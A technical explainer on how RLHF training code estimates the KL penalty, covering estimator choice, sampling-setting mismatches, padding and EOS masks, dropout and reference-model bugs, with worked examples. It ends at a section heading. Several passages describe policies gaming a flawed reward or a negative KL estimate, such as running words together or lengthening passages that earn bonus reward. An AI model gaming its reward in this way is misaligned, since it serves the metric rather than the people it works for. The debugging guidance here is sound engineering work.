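# Practical pitfalls of the KL penalty in RLHF implementations

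## How RLHF code computes the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written examples of the task. They then collect human judgments of which of two responses is better and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. In the last step, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, written π. It generates responses to prompts (the rollouts), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than a second network predicted and lowers the probability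 of tokens that led to less. PPO also clips each change to limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy.

### The objective

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy trained hard enough against it will find text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, lists the symptoms: repeated text, switches of language, too many special characters. The standard protection is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, written π_ref. This is a frozen model, usually the policy's own starting point. The quantity that training tries to maximize is then

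R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r(x, y) the reward model's score, and β a coefficient that converts drift into units of reward. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y given x) · log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)]

The KL penalty is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. It grows large when the policy gives high probability to text that is very unlikely under the reference model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* explains this by describing KL as the extra length that results from encoding data with a code built for the wrong distribution, since no code is shorter on average than the one built for the right distribution.

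The penalty is a price, and a policy can decide the trade in favor of drift. In two of their runs with a small model of one billion parameters, Huang and colleagues saw the KL reach about 50 and 85. At their β of 0.05 that cost 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, and the total reward still went up. An automated judge preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and on inspection the policy was running its words together without spaces. So the number that stands for KL in the code has to be right, because the optimizer will trade against whatever number it gets. (Code can also put the penalty in the loss instead of the reward, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss, and several 2026 recipes drop it, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*.)

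### From the formula to the code

Training code cannot evaluate the formula directly, because the sum runs over every possible response. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that this set is infinite and that an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist for neural language models. Capping the response length makes the set finite, but still too large to sum over. OpenAI's 2019 RLHF experiments used 24-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10^113 different responses.

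What saves the situation is that KL is an average over the policy's own responses, and the rollouts are a sample of those. The code can therefore score the rollouts it already has under both models and average the difference. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the whole calculation goes token by token:

1. The policy generates a response to the prompt.
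2. Both models read the prompt and response in a single pass. Neither samples anything here; each outputs, at every position, scores (logits) for all possible next tokens.
3. The code converts the logits to log-probabilities and picks out the one for the token that actually came next. The output at one position belongs to the token one place to the right, so the two arrays have to be shifted against each other.
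4. It subtracts: log π(token) − log π_ref(token). This is the log-ratio.
5. It applies a mask, an array that zeroes out positions that should not count, such as the padding tokens that bring short responses up to the length of the longest in the batch.
6. It multiplies each remaining value by β and subtracts it from the reward. The sum of the log-ratios over the response is the KL estimate for that response.

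Lambert's teaching example of this calculation takes about ten lines and leaves out the mask. Real training code needs one.

Much of what practitioners know about these steps comes from two documents with almost the same title, both led by Shengyi Huang. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, examines the code OpenAI released with its 2019 paper, which trained GPT-2 to continue text in a positive or a descriptive style. The N+ paper, from 2024, reproduces a later OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts (the "TL;DR" task), using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The 2019 code samples a fixed number of tokens, even past an end-of-sequence token, and adjusts β during training, while the N+ setup cuts responses off at that token and holds β at 0.05.

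In the blog post's small example of the reward layout, the phrase "usually, he would" splits into four tokens. The first is the prompt and the other three are the response. The reference model gives the response tokens log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690. After one update, the log-ratios are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. The reward model gives the whole response a score of 0.4. With β at 0.15, the 2019 code's starting value, the rewards are as follows.

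| | First token | Second token | Last token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | −0.332 | −0.043 | 0.635 | 0.261 |
| Minus β × log-ratio | 0.050 | 0.006 | −0.095 | −0.039 |
| Reward-model score | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reward for PPO | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 | 0.361 |

(The post's own formula lacks the minus sign in front of β, and its log-probabilities for the updated policy contain a misprint. Values of −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339 would produce the log-ratios above.)

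The code applies a KL penalty to every token and adds the score once, at the end of the response. Both Huang projects weight later rewards the same as earlier ones, so the rewards add up to the score minus β times the summed log-ratio. This is the RLHF objective with an estimate in place of the true KL. Applying the penalty per token lets PPO attribute the drift to specific tokens. When responses are padded, the score must go on the last real token, so *get_rewards_ppo* in PyTorch's torchtune library takes an index of valid positions.

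### Three formulas for the estimate

The log-ratio is the most obvious estimate of KL from a single token, though code often uses one of two others. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post that most RLHF libraries cite, named the three k1, k2 and k3. Write r for the ratio π_ref(token) / π(token), which has nothing to do with the reward r(x, y). Then:

- k1 = log π − log π_ref = −log r
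- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL is then 0.7 · log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.1) = 0.154.

| | If the policy draws A | If it draws B | Average over draws | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.251 | 1.099 | 0.154 | 0.62 |
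| k2 | 0.032 | 0.603 | 0.203 | 0.26 |
| k3 | 0.034 | 0.432 | 0.154 | 0.18 |

k1 has the right average and is therefore unbiased, but it is noisy, and it is negative on 70% of draws. Nothing is wrong when that happens. A is a token the policy likes less than the reference model does, so its log-ratio has to be negative, and the occasional B makes up for it. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it averages 0.203, about a third too high. k3 is never negative either, because log r is at most r − 1 for every r, and it keeps the right average: the term it adds to k1, r − 1, averages to zero over the policy's draws.

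Schulman compared k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions, using ten million samples. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. At a true KL of 0.5, the gap in standard deviation was much smaller, at 2 times the KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and the bias of k2 rose to 25%. He concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

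A negative KL estimate in the logs is harmless for a single token or short response, but a batch average over thousands of tokens that stays negative is a warning sign. In the two-token example, the average of k1 is negative about 15% of the time over ten independent draws, about 0.5% of the time over a hundred, and practically never over a thousand. The exception is the very beginning of training, when the true KL is tiny. In Schulman's case, where the KL is 0.005, it takes 1,600 samples for the average of k1 to be two standard errors above zero, so a few early batches with slightly negative averages don't show that anything is wrong.

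A persistently negative KL estimate is also harmful in itself. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* explains that the code subtracts β times the estimate from the reward, so a policy that can push the estimate below zero earns extra reward. This can be easier than learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

k3 cannot go negative, which sounds like a cure and is closer to a loss of the alarm. Its correct average depends on the tokens being real draws from the distribution that the code scores. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation of a similar function in another library, warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. A curve of plausible positive numbers is then compatible with a fault that k1 might have exposed. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of the widely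 used TRL library and modeled on the N+ paper, uses k1 by default and offers k3 as an option.

k3 has a second weakness, which normal distributions with similar means do not bring out. Take a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference model 0.5. k1 is −6.2 on that token, and k3 is 493. The policy draws it once in a thousand times, so most batches of modest size miss it, and the one that catches it gets an enormous penalty. verl, a training library from ByteDance, caps k3 at 10 per token to keep the computation stable. In this example the cap removes 98% of the value and with it the guarantee of a correct average.

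Amini and colleagues measured the instability in a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, drawing 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The KL from the original model was 6.76 per response. With one response per estimate, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3's average was off because of numerical trouble in computing r. They applied k3 to the ratio for the entire response, which is the product of all the token ratios, so these figures overstate the problem for code that applies k3 to each token separately. In both cases, the instability comes from rare draws on which r is huge.

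Their proposal avoids the choice between the three formulas by computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position, instead of using only the token drawn. The code can do this because both models already output probabilities for the full vocabulary. In the two-token example, this gives 0.154 whether the policy draws A or B. The only remaining randomness is in the text that precedes each position. The estimate is unbiased, never negative, and provably no noisier than k1. In the movie-review experiment, its standard deviation was 0.11.

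The new estimator also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each method, at values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% used the new estimator. These results come from one small model on one easy task, so the size of the gain elsewhere is uncertain. The estimator adds little computation compared with running the model, but the code has to keep a whole distribution for each token, where k1 needs one number. Schulman cites the simplicity of storing only log-probabilities as a reason for sampling. Amini and colleagues found no open-source RLHF library that used their estimator, and verl's source still has a "full" option that raises a not-implemented error.

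### The start-of-training check

The KL code can be tested quickly before the first update, when the policy and the reference model are normally the same network with the same weights. They assign the same probability to every token, so every log-ratio is zero, and so are k1, k2 and k3. In the blog post's example, the three log-ratios at this stage are exactly [0, 0, 0]. The test should check that each token's value is zero, apart from rounding error, because positive and negative mistakes can cancel in an average. A batch of a few responses is enough.

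The check is valid only if training starts from the reference model. TRL ensures this when the user supplies no reference model, because the trainer then copies the policy. Lambert notes that some setups instead use an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as the reference, in which case the first value need not be zero. TRL logs the KL from the reference model as "objective/kl". This is easy to confuse with "policy/approxkl_avg", which is logged next to it but compares the policy with its own previous version, so it can't be used for this check.

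A nonzero value means that the code scores the same token differently under two identical models, and the error is somewhere in steps 2 to 5. The check does not catch errors in step 1. Identical models assign the same probability to every token, including tokens that the policy would rarely produce under the distribution the code scores. A run with the wrong sampling settings therefore starts at zero and goes wrong only after the policy starts to change.

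## Negative KL estimates from mismatched temperature, top-k, top-p and minimum length

Text-generation software often modifies the model's distribution before sampling tokens. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. A minimum length blocks the end-of-sequence (EOS) token until the response is long enough. If the scoring code ignores these settings, it averages the log-probability ratio between the policy and the reference model over tokens that were not sampled from the policy distribution it scores.

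In the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user had read in TRL's FAQ that these generation settings can make the KL estimate negative, and asked why. The only reply asked which settings the user meant. A one-line identity explains how the estimate can become negative.

### The sampler identity

Let μ be the distribution that the tokens really come from. Adding and subtracting log μ inside the average log-ratio gives

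E_μ[log π − log π_ref] = KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π)

The second term vanishes under pure sampling because μ equals π, which leaves the true KL. With any other sampler, the code computes a difference between two divergences, and the result is negative whenever the sampler is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

In the two-token example of the previous section (policy 0.7 and 0.3, reference model 0.9 and 0.1), the log-ratio is −0.251 for A and 1.099 for B. A sharper sampler picks A more often, so the negative value gets more weight. The k1 and k3 columns below use both models' log-probabilities at temperature 1, while the last column uses them at the sampler's own temperature.

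| Sampling | Share of A | Average k1 | Average k3 | Average k1, matched temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.70 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.127 | 0.146 | 0.175 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.224 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | −0.042 | 0.096 | 0.263 |
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 1.00 | −0.251 | 0.034 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, the sampler's KL is 0.015 from the reference model and 0.057 from the policy. Subtracting the second from the first gives the −0.042 in the table. The estimate changes sign at a temperature of about 0.57. Milder settings also distort it. At 0.9, k1 would be 17% too low here if the scoring code ignored the temperature. Qwen uses a temperature of 0.9 in a training example it publishes for the ms-swift library.

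The KL estimate can also be too high. If the two models swap places, so that the policy is the sharper one, the true KL is 0.116, but sampling at temperature 0.7 gives an estimate of 0.195. Sampling at a low temperature makes the KL penalty too small for a policy that is flatter than its reference model and too large for one that is sharper.

Early in training, this error can be much larger than the KL itself. Suppose the policy starts at the reference model's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and moves to 0.89 and 0.11. The true KL is 0.0005, but sampling at temperature 0.5 gives an estimate of −0.0096. If the policy moves to 0.91 and 0.09 instead, the true KL is 0.0006 and the estimate is +0.0099. For small changes, the true KL grows with the square of the change, while the error grows in proportion to the change. The estimate then mostly indicates whether the policy has become flatter or sharper,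 and is a poor measure of how far it has moved.

k3 stays positive in every row of the table. At temperature 0.5 it averages 0.096, which looks like a healthy KL and is more than a third too low. Version 0.11.4 of TRL's PPO trainer, whose documentation Hugging Face keeps online, also offered the absolute value and the square of the log-ratio as penalties, and these hide the sign in the same way.

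### What a negative estimate pays

A negative estimate increases the reward. At β = 0.05 and a temperature of 0.5, each token in the example adds 0.002, so 500 such tokens add about one point. According to Hugging Face's FAQ, the estimate can fall without limit, until the reward model's score is small by comparison.

A negative KL estimate makes the reward too high, but it doesn't make PPO prefer the wrong token in a given context. A still gets a higher reward than B, as it should when the policy has moved away from A, and PPO still pushes the policy back toward the reference model at that position. However, each token in a passage where the estimate is negative adds a positive reward on average, and PPO credits earlier tokens with the rewards that follow them. The policy can therefore increase its reward by steering into such passages or making them longer.

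Negative KL estimates appear directly in TRL's logs as negative values of "objective/kl". Hugging Face advises in its logging guide that this value should stay positive. It follows from the definitions of the logged quantities that a negative estimate also puts "objective/rlhf_reward", the total, above "objective/scores", the part that comes from the reward model, whereas a KL term that works as a penalty can only lower the total.

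### Top-k and top-p

When the sampler cuts off part of the vocabulary, the identity takes a simpler form. Call the kept set S, and write π(S) for the total probability that the policy gives it. The sampler is the policy restricted to S and rescaled, which makes KL(μ ‖ π) equal to −log π(S). The average log-ratio becomes

KL(μ ‖ π_ref) + log π(S)

The second term is never positive. With top-p sampling it is also bounded below, because π(S) is always at least p. For p = 0.95, the average cannot fall below log 0.95, or about −0.051 per token. That error is tolerable for one token, but it could add up to about −51 over a 1,000-token response.

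Top-k sampling has no comparable floor. Suppose the reference model gives two common words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over forty rare tokens. The policy has flattened to 0.4 and 0.2 for the common words, with 0.4 spread evenly over the same forty tokens. With k = 2, the sampler picks only the common words. Both have a log-ratio of log(2/3) = −0.405, so that is also the KL estimate, while the true KL is +0.311. The positive contribution comes entirely from the rare tokens, which the sampler never draws even though the policy gives them four times as much probability as the reference model does.

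Hugging Face describes this case in the FAQ. The policy smooths out its distribution, and the top-k tokens become less likely than under the reference model, but the sampler still selects them. The penalty no longer works at all here. Both words get the same bonus, so PPO doesn't favor either, and nothing lowers the probability of the rare tokens. The problem is hidden as long as everyone samples with k = 2, but someone who later samples from this model without truncation will get a rare token 40% of the time.

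### Minimum length

A minimum length can produce much larger errors. Suppose it prevents the sampler from ending the response at a position where the reference model assigns probability 0.9 to a word and 0.1 to EOS, while the policy assigns them 0.01 and 0.99. The sampler must draw the word, whose log-ratio is log(0.01/0.9) = −4.5. The true KL is +2.2, which comes from the EOS token that the sampler cannot draw.

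At β = 0.05, each forced word adds 0.225 to the reward, so twenty of them add 4.5, which equals the reward-model score of a sample summary that Huang and colleagues print. A policy could plausibly reach this state just because training favors short answers. It would then learn to assign high probability to EOS early, including at positions where the sampler blocks it, and the penalty does not apply to an EOS token that is never sampled.

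k3 fails in the opposite direction. It gives 84.5 for each forced word, 38 times the true KL, so the bonus turns into an enormous fine.

TRL's FAQ has described this case in two contradictory ways. In the version the forum user quotes, the policy gives EOS a very high probability and all other tokens a very low one. The July 2024 wording reverses these probabilities. The earlier version is right. Under the later wording, with 0.99 on the word and 0.01 on EOS, the forced word's log-ratio would be log(0.99/0.9), or +0.095, so the estimate would not go negative. The mistake matters a little because Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation still listed the FAQ among its guides in August 2026, and someone who debugs from the later wording will look for the wrong symptom.

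### Temperature, and models scored differently

RLHF code has long sampled at temperatures other than 1. Huang and colleagues used 0.7 for their summarization runs. OpenAI's 2019 code, which they described in an earlier post, divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. When they left this step out in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

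The identity predicts this rise in KL when a policy becomes sharper than its reference model, as policies often do in reinforcement learning. The test can't isolate the penalty, because leaving out the division also disturbs the PPO update, which uses the same log-probabilities to decide how far to move the policy. The post gives no numbers for the test.

Dividing only one model's logits by the temperature causes a different error, which the start-of-training check can detect. Suppose both models give A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and we sample at temperature 0.5. If the code scales only the policy's logits, the policy's probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the average log-ratio is 0.066 instead of 0. Scaling only the reference model's logits gives −0.066. The first version is a true KL divergence, so it can't be negative, but it reaches zero at the wrong policy. Its minimum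 is where the policy's unscaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, because sharpening turns these into the reference model's 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty therefore pulls the policy away from its starting point from the first update.

This can happen without any change to the training code. Many setups generate rollouts with a separate inference engine such as vLLM, which can return log-probabilities along with the text. Version 0.10.2 of vLLM changed the meaning of its "processed logprobs". According to the thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, they now include the temperature, any repetition penalties and the top-k or top-p cut. A trainer that takes the policy's log-probabilities from vLLM and the reference model's from an ordinary forward pass then compares a truncated distribution with a full one.

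The thread is weak evidence of harm, however. Its author, who was working on the prime-rl training library, had seen worse reward curves after the upgrade and suspected the sampler. Exporting the log-probabilities right after temperature scaling made no difference, and the cause turned out to be the trainer's own code for loading checkpoints. (Even with matching settings the two sets of numbers differ somewhat. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user compared them at temperature 0.7 on both sides and found gaps that come from numerical precision, a subject of the next section.)

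### A KL of −5,529.82

The most extreme reported value comes from a forum post, *Unstable PPO training*. The poster was training a small Gemma model with TRL, using a reward model that judges whether a paragraph answers a question. TRL warned that the KL had reached −5,529.82, which "might be a precursor for failed training", and suggested checking the generation settings. Soon the statistics contained undefined values, and then generation failed.

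A sampling mismatch, the cause suggested in the warning, does not explain the average PPO ratio in the same log, which was about 2.4 quadrillion. This ratio divides the policy's probability for a token by its probability before the update. Both probabilities come from scoring the same token, so the ratio starts at 1 regardless of how the text was sampled. For the average to reach 2.4 quadrillion, at least one token's log-probability must have risen by 35. It seems more likely that the policy's weights were diverging or that the log-probabilities were wrong for some other reason. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure, which fits the first explanation.

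The author also tried a different number format, an explicit EOS token, other gradient-accumulation steps and a minimum length. None of these helped, and setting a minimum length is itself a known source of negative estimates. Nobody in the thread found the cause.

### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix is to sample from the policy without modifying its distribution. For PPO, Hugging Face recommends turning sampling on and disabling minimum length (−1), top-k (0) and top-p (1.0). The FAQ's list omits temperature, which must also be 1 for the same reason. Capping the number of new tokens is harmless because it doesn't change how the sampler picks each token. Hugging Face reports that these settings usually cause no problems, and suggests returning to them whenever a negative KL appears to see whether it persists.

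The settings the generator actually uses are worth checking. Huang and colleagues tried to switch off the EOS token in the call, but the configuration stored with a Hugging Face model overrode that setting.

Pure sampling lowers text quality. If the policy assigns a total probability of 0.1% to junk tokens at every position, 63% of 1,000-token responses will contain at least one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, defends top-k and top-p sampling in training on these grounds, since they keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming optimization targets.

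If temperature is the only mismatch, the code can divide both models' logits by the sampler's temperature. This takes one line per model and gives a valid KL estimate, which averages to at least zero. However, it estimates the KL between the sharpened distributions, which in the table is 0.224 at temperature 0.7, compared with 0.154 at temperature 1. A β tuned at one temperature will therefore be too strong or too weak at another. The penalty also controls drift in text sampled at the training temperature, but people may later use the model at a different one.

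Correcting for truncated sampling also requires the scoring code to know which tokens the sampler kept. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a method called Keep Sampling Mask, which saves the set of kept tokens at each position during generation and applies it to the policy again during training. The paper uses this method because PPO-style reweighting breaks down when the old and new policies allow different tokens. It reports that combining the method with top-p sampling kept the model's language consistent, but it gives no figures and does not mention the reference model.

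The reference model needs the same mask for the KL penalty. Masking only the policy repeats the one-sided error described above, so the estimate starts above zero. Masking both models also handles a blocked EOS token. In the minimum-length example, the word is the only token left, so both models give it a probability of 1 and the log-ratio is zero.

Storing a full mask over GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 6 kilobytes per token, although for top-k a short list of token IDs is enough. A more serious drawback of this fix is that the estimate ignores everything outside the kept set. In the top-k example, both models split the kept probability two to one, so the masked KL is exactly zero even though the policy has moved 30% of its probability to rare tokens. With the mask, the KL term no longer rewards this drift, but it doesn't penalize it either.

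Code can also keep the sampler unchanged and multiply each token's KL estimate by π(token)/μ(token). At temperature 0.5 in the two-token example, A gets a weight of 0.83 and B a weight of 1.93, and the average of k1 returns to 0.154. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies k3 by a ratio of this kind to correct for rollouts from a slightly older policy. The weights add noise when the two distributions are far apart. They also require the sampler's exact probabilities, so vLLM's new definition is the useful one here. They can't correct for truncation, because tokens that are never sampled can't be reweighted.

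Amini and colleagues recommend computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position because it has low noise. It also does not depend on which token the sampler picked, so it is 0.154 in every row of the table and 2.2 at the blocked EOS position. The sampler affects it only through the preceding text. Hugging Face lists this calculation as the "full" option in TRL 0.11.4, apparently an exception to Amini and colleagues' finding that no open-source library used it. In *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, Wang et al. (2026) reduce its memory use with a truncated sum and correct for older rollouts with importance weights. They report results close to the exact value with almost no variance.

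## Wrong log-probabilities from end tokens, padding, dropout and numerical precision

To get the KL right, the code has to sample from the unmodified policy, average the log-ratio over the right tokens, and use comparable log-probabilities from the two models.

### Which tokens count

Suppose a batch holds two responses, and the code pads the shorter one to the length of the longer. The sums in the last column are KL estimates for the shorter response.

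| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long response | It | is | in | France | . | EOS | |
| Short response | Paris | . | EOS | padding | padding | padding | |
| Its log-ratios | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Correct mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
| Mask that drops EOS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

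The mask must keep every token up to and including EOS, because the policy chose all of them. It must drop everything after that.

Without a mask over padding, the KL estimate turns negative. The policy never samples the padding tokens, so no positive log-ratios offset their negative ones. In the 53-token window that Huang and colleagues used for summaries, a 20-token response leaves 33 padding positions. At a log-ratio of −0.5 each and β = 0.05, they add 0.83 to the reward. Under PPO, this bonus reinforces stopping early, so the policy learns to write shorter responses. If the code puts k1 in the loss instead of the reward, training directly lowers the policy's log-probability for padding, without limit.

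There is little direct evidence that policies exploit padding. Leandro von Werra, who started TRL, wrote in a forum reply that he needed his own decoding function because the model "would exploit several aspects" of the standard one, but he did not name padding as one of them.

The start-of-training check misses all of this, since log-ratios of zero add up to zero under any mask. Two other tests work before the first update. Adding padding should not change the masked sum of the policy's log-probabilities, and the number of tokens the mask keeps should equal the response length, including EOS.

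### EOS as the padding token

GPT-2 has no padding token, so implementations often pad with EOS. Code that then masks every token equal to the padding token also masks the real EOS.

Suppose that at some position the reference model ends the response with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues with a particular word, while the policy ends it with probability 0.5 and otherwise continues with the same word. The log-ratio is 1.609 for EOS and −0.588 for the word, and the true KL is 0.511. If the mask drops EOS, the position contributes −0.294 on average. This negative value looks just like a sampling mismatch in the logs, even though the sampler is fine. With the same mask, k3 would give 0.106, about a fifth of the true value. If the PPO loss also uses this mask, the policy gets no direct training signal on the choice to stop.

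The N+ paper (Huang et al.) advises against using the same token for EOS and padding. During supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning starts, the code masks padding out of the loss. If EOS is the padding token, the model therefore never learns to produce it and often doesn't stop writing. With a separate padding token, the paper's final models always learned to end their summaries. The paper reports no comparison run with a shared token, but the mechanism is fairly clear without one.

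Hugging Face's FAQ nevertheless recommends EOS as the padding token during generation, on the grounds that most such models have no padding token. The two recommendations are compatible because padding during generation only fills rows that have already finished, and no training takes place, so any token will do. Problems arise when later code infers the mask from token identity. Sharing the token is safe if every mask comes from positions or recorded lengths. In fine-tuning, the real EOS must also stay in the loss.

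GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a second network. TRL's code for it selects tokens by position, keeping every token up to and including the first EOS in each response, or the whole response if there is no EOS.

The reward model's score also depends on how EOS and padding tokens are handled. Huang and colleagues read the score at the position just before the first padding token, which is normally EOS. If EOS is also used as the padding token, this rule selects the token before EOS instead. In one of their examples, the reward model outputs 0.65 at EOS, 0.24 at the question mark before it, and −3.93 two tokens before the question mark.

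### Text after EOS, and responses without one

OpenAI's 2019 code kept sampling tokens after an EOS. These tokens are real samples from the policy, so their log-ratios don't bias the KL estimate the way padding does. However, including them in the penalty penalizes the policy for text that nobody will read. The code should cut the response at EOS and mask the rest.

(The two documents led by Huang disagree about OpenAI's later summarization code. Huang and colleagues wrote in the blog post that it stops sampling at EOS, while the N+ paper describes it as sampling a fixed 48 tokens and then replacing everything after EOS with padding. With a correct mask, the KL estimate is the same.)

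Some responses reach the length limit without an EOS token. The reward model was trained to score text only at that token, so its scores for these responses aren't meaningful. Huang and colleagues describe an "EOS trick" that gives every such response a fixed score of −1. The 2019 code similarly gave a score of −1 to any response without a period between tokens 16 and 24.

TRL's version, the missing_eos_penalty option, subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it. It is off by default, although Hugging Face recommends it and uses 1.0 in its example commands. Replacing the score can reward a policy for not stopping when its responses are bad. For example, Huang and colleagues print a summary from a fine-tuned model that scored −3.42. Without EOS, the same text would score −1 under the replacement rule, while subtracting 1.0 would give −4.42. However, subtraction relies on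 the reward model's score for text without EOS, which the model was not trained to score.

Both versions normally push the policy to produce EOS sooner. The KL penalty can limit this only if the mask keeps the EOS token.

### Padding on the left

Prompts also differ in length, and their padding goes on the left because generation continues from the last position. The network therefore needs another mask, the attention mask, to keep it from attending to the padding.

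TRL's GRPO trainer left out the attention mask when it scored responses. *Fix Attention Masking in GRPO* (andyl98, 2025) demonstrated the error with two arithmetic prompts and a small Qwen model. The shorter prompt had 9 real tokens and 36 padding tokens, and its log-probabilities at the first response position were off by 1.59 on average across the vocabulary. The longer prompt needed no padding, and its error was exactly zero.

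The start-of-training check would have passed here too, because the policy and the reference model went through the same faulty function. But the sampler used the clean prompt and the scoring code did not, so the KL estimate can be too low, too high or negative, as with mismatched sampling settings.

The fix, merged in February 2025, joins the prompt's attention mask to the response mask. andyl98 had first proposed masking every token equal to the padding token, but a TRL maintainer objected that this token can occasionally occur within real text. The KL term did not count padding, because the loss already applied the response mask, and the maintainer corrected a commenter who thought otherwise.

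Such mistakes can affect more than the KL. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) added controlled amounts of padding to the inputs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Even small amounts shifted the models' internal representations, and the smaller models wrote worse text.

Wrong position indices can also distort log-probabilities. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position, so the first real token needs index 0 however much padding precedes it. For a prompt with two padding tokens, one real token and a three-token response, the attention mask is [0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Subtracting the mask from its running total gives the correct indices, [0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3]. Hugging Face's generation function does this automatically, but the model's ordinary forward pass does not, as a user points out in the forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2*. Scoring code therefore has to pass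 the indices in. Generation code should leave them out, because the output collapsed when Huang and colleagues passed them to the generation function. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama and Qwen, depend on the distance between tokens, so a uniform shift hardly affects them.

Padding on the left or the right makes little difference if the masks are correct. Huang and colleagues found that switching sides changed the average score from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by 0.0005.

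### Dropout

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Two passes over the same text then give different log-probabilities, and Huang and colleagues note that this makes the KL penalty unreliable. Dropout also shifts PPO's probability ratio, which should start at 1. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off throughout, as OpenAI did for policy training in 2019.

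The error from dropout during scoring does not average out. Suppose both models give tokens A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy generates without dropout. During scoring, dropout changes the policy's probability for A to 0.95 or 0.85, equally often. k1 then averages −0.016 per token and k3 averages +0.020, though the models are identical. Over 500 tokens, the totals are −8 and +10. The k1 average is negative because sampled tokens have a higher average log-probability under the distribution they came from than under any altered version of it.

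The start-of-training check detects ordinary dropout but not dropout inside a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to a frozen model. In the standard setup, the adapter's output starts at zero, so dropout has no effect on it until after the first update. Developers can detect this dropout by scoring the same batch twice later in the run and comparing the log-probabilities.

### A reference model with different inputs

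Open-R1-Video, a project that trains a model to answer questions about videos, had a bug that the check detects immediately. *R1-Video-fixbug* (Hui-design, 2025) reports that the code passed the video to the policy but not to the reference model. The reference model therefore scored answers without the video, and the KL started above zero. The open-r1-multimodal project had the same bug with images.

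The fix added the missing argument to the reference model's call. Hui-design expected a limited effect because β was only 0.04, but reports, without figures, that performance improved after the project adopted the fix. The effect depends on more than the size of β, because the penalty falls on exactly the words that depend on the video. If the policy gives "red" a probability of 0.9 after processing the video, and the reference model gives it 0.1 without the video, the log-ratio is 2.2. The penalty then pulls the policy toward the answer it would give without the video.

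Compressing the reference model to 4 bits per weight to save memory causes a milder form of the same error. The penalty has its minimum at the wrong policy, as it does when code divides only the policy's logits by the temperature. Here, that policy is the compressed model with its rounding errors.

### Numerical precision

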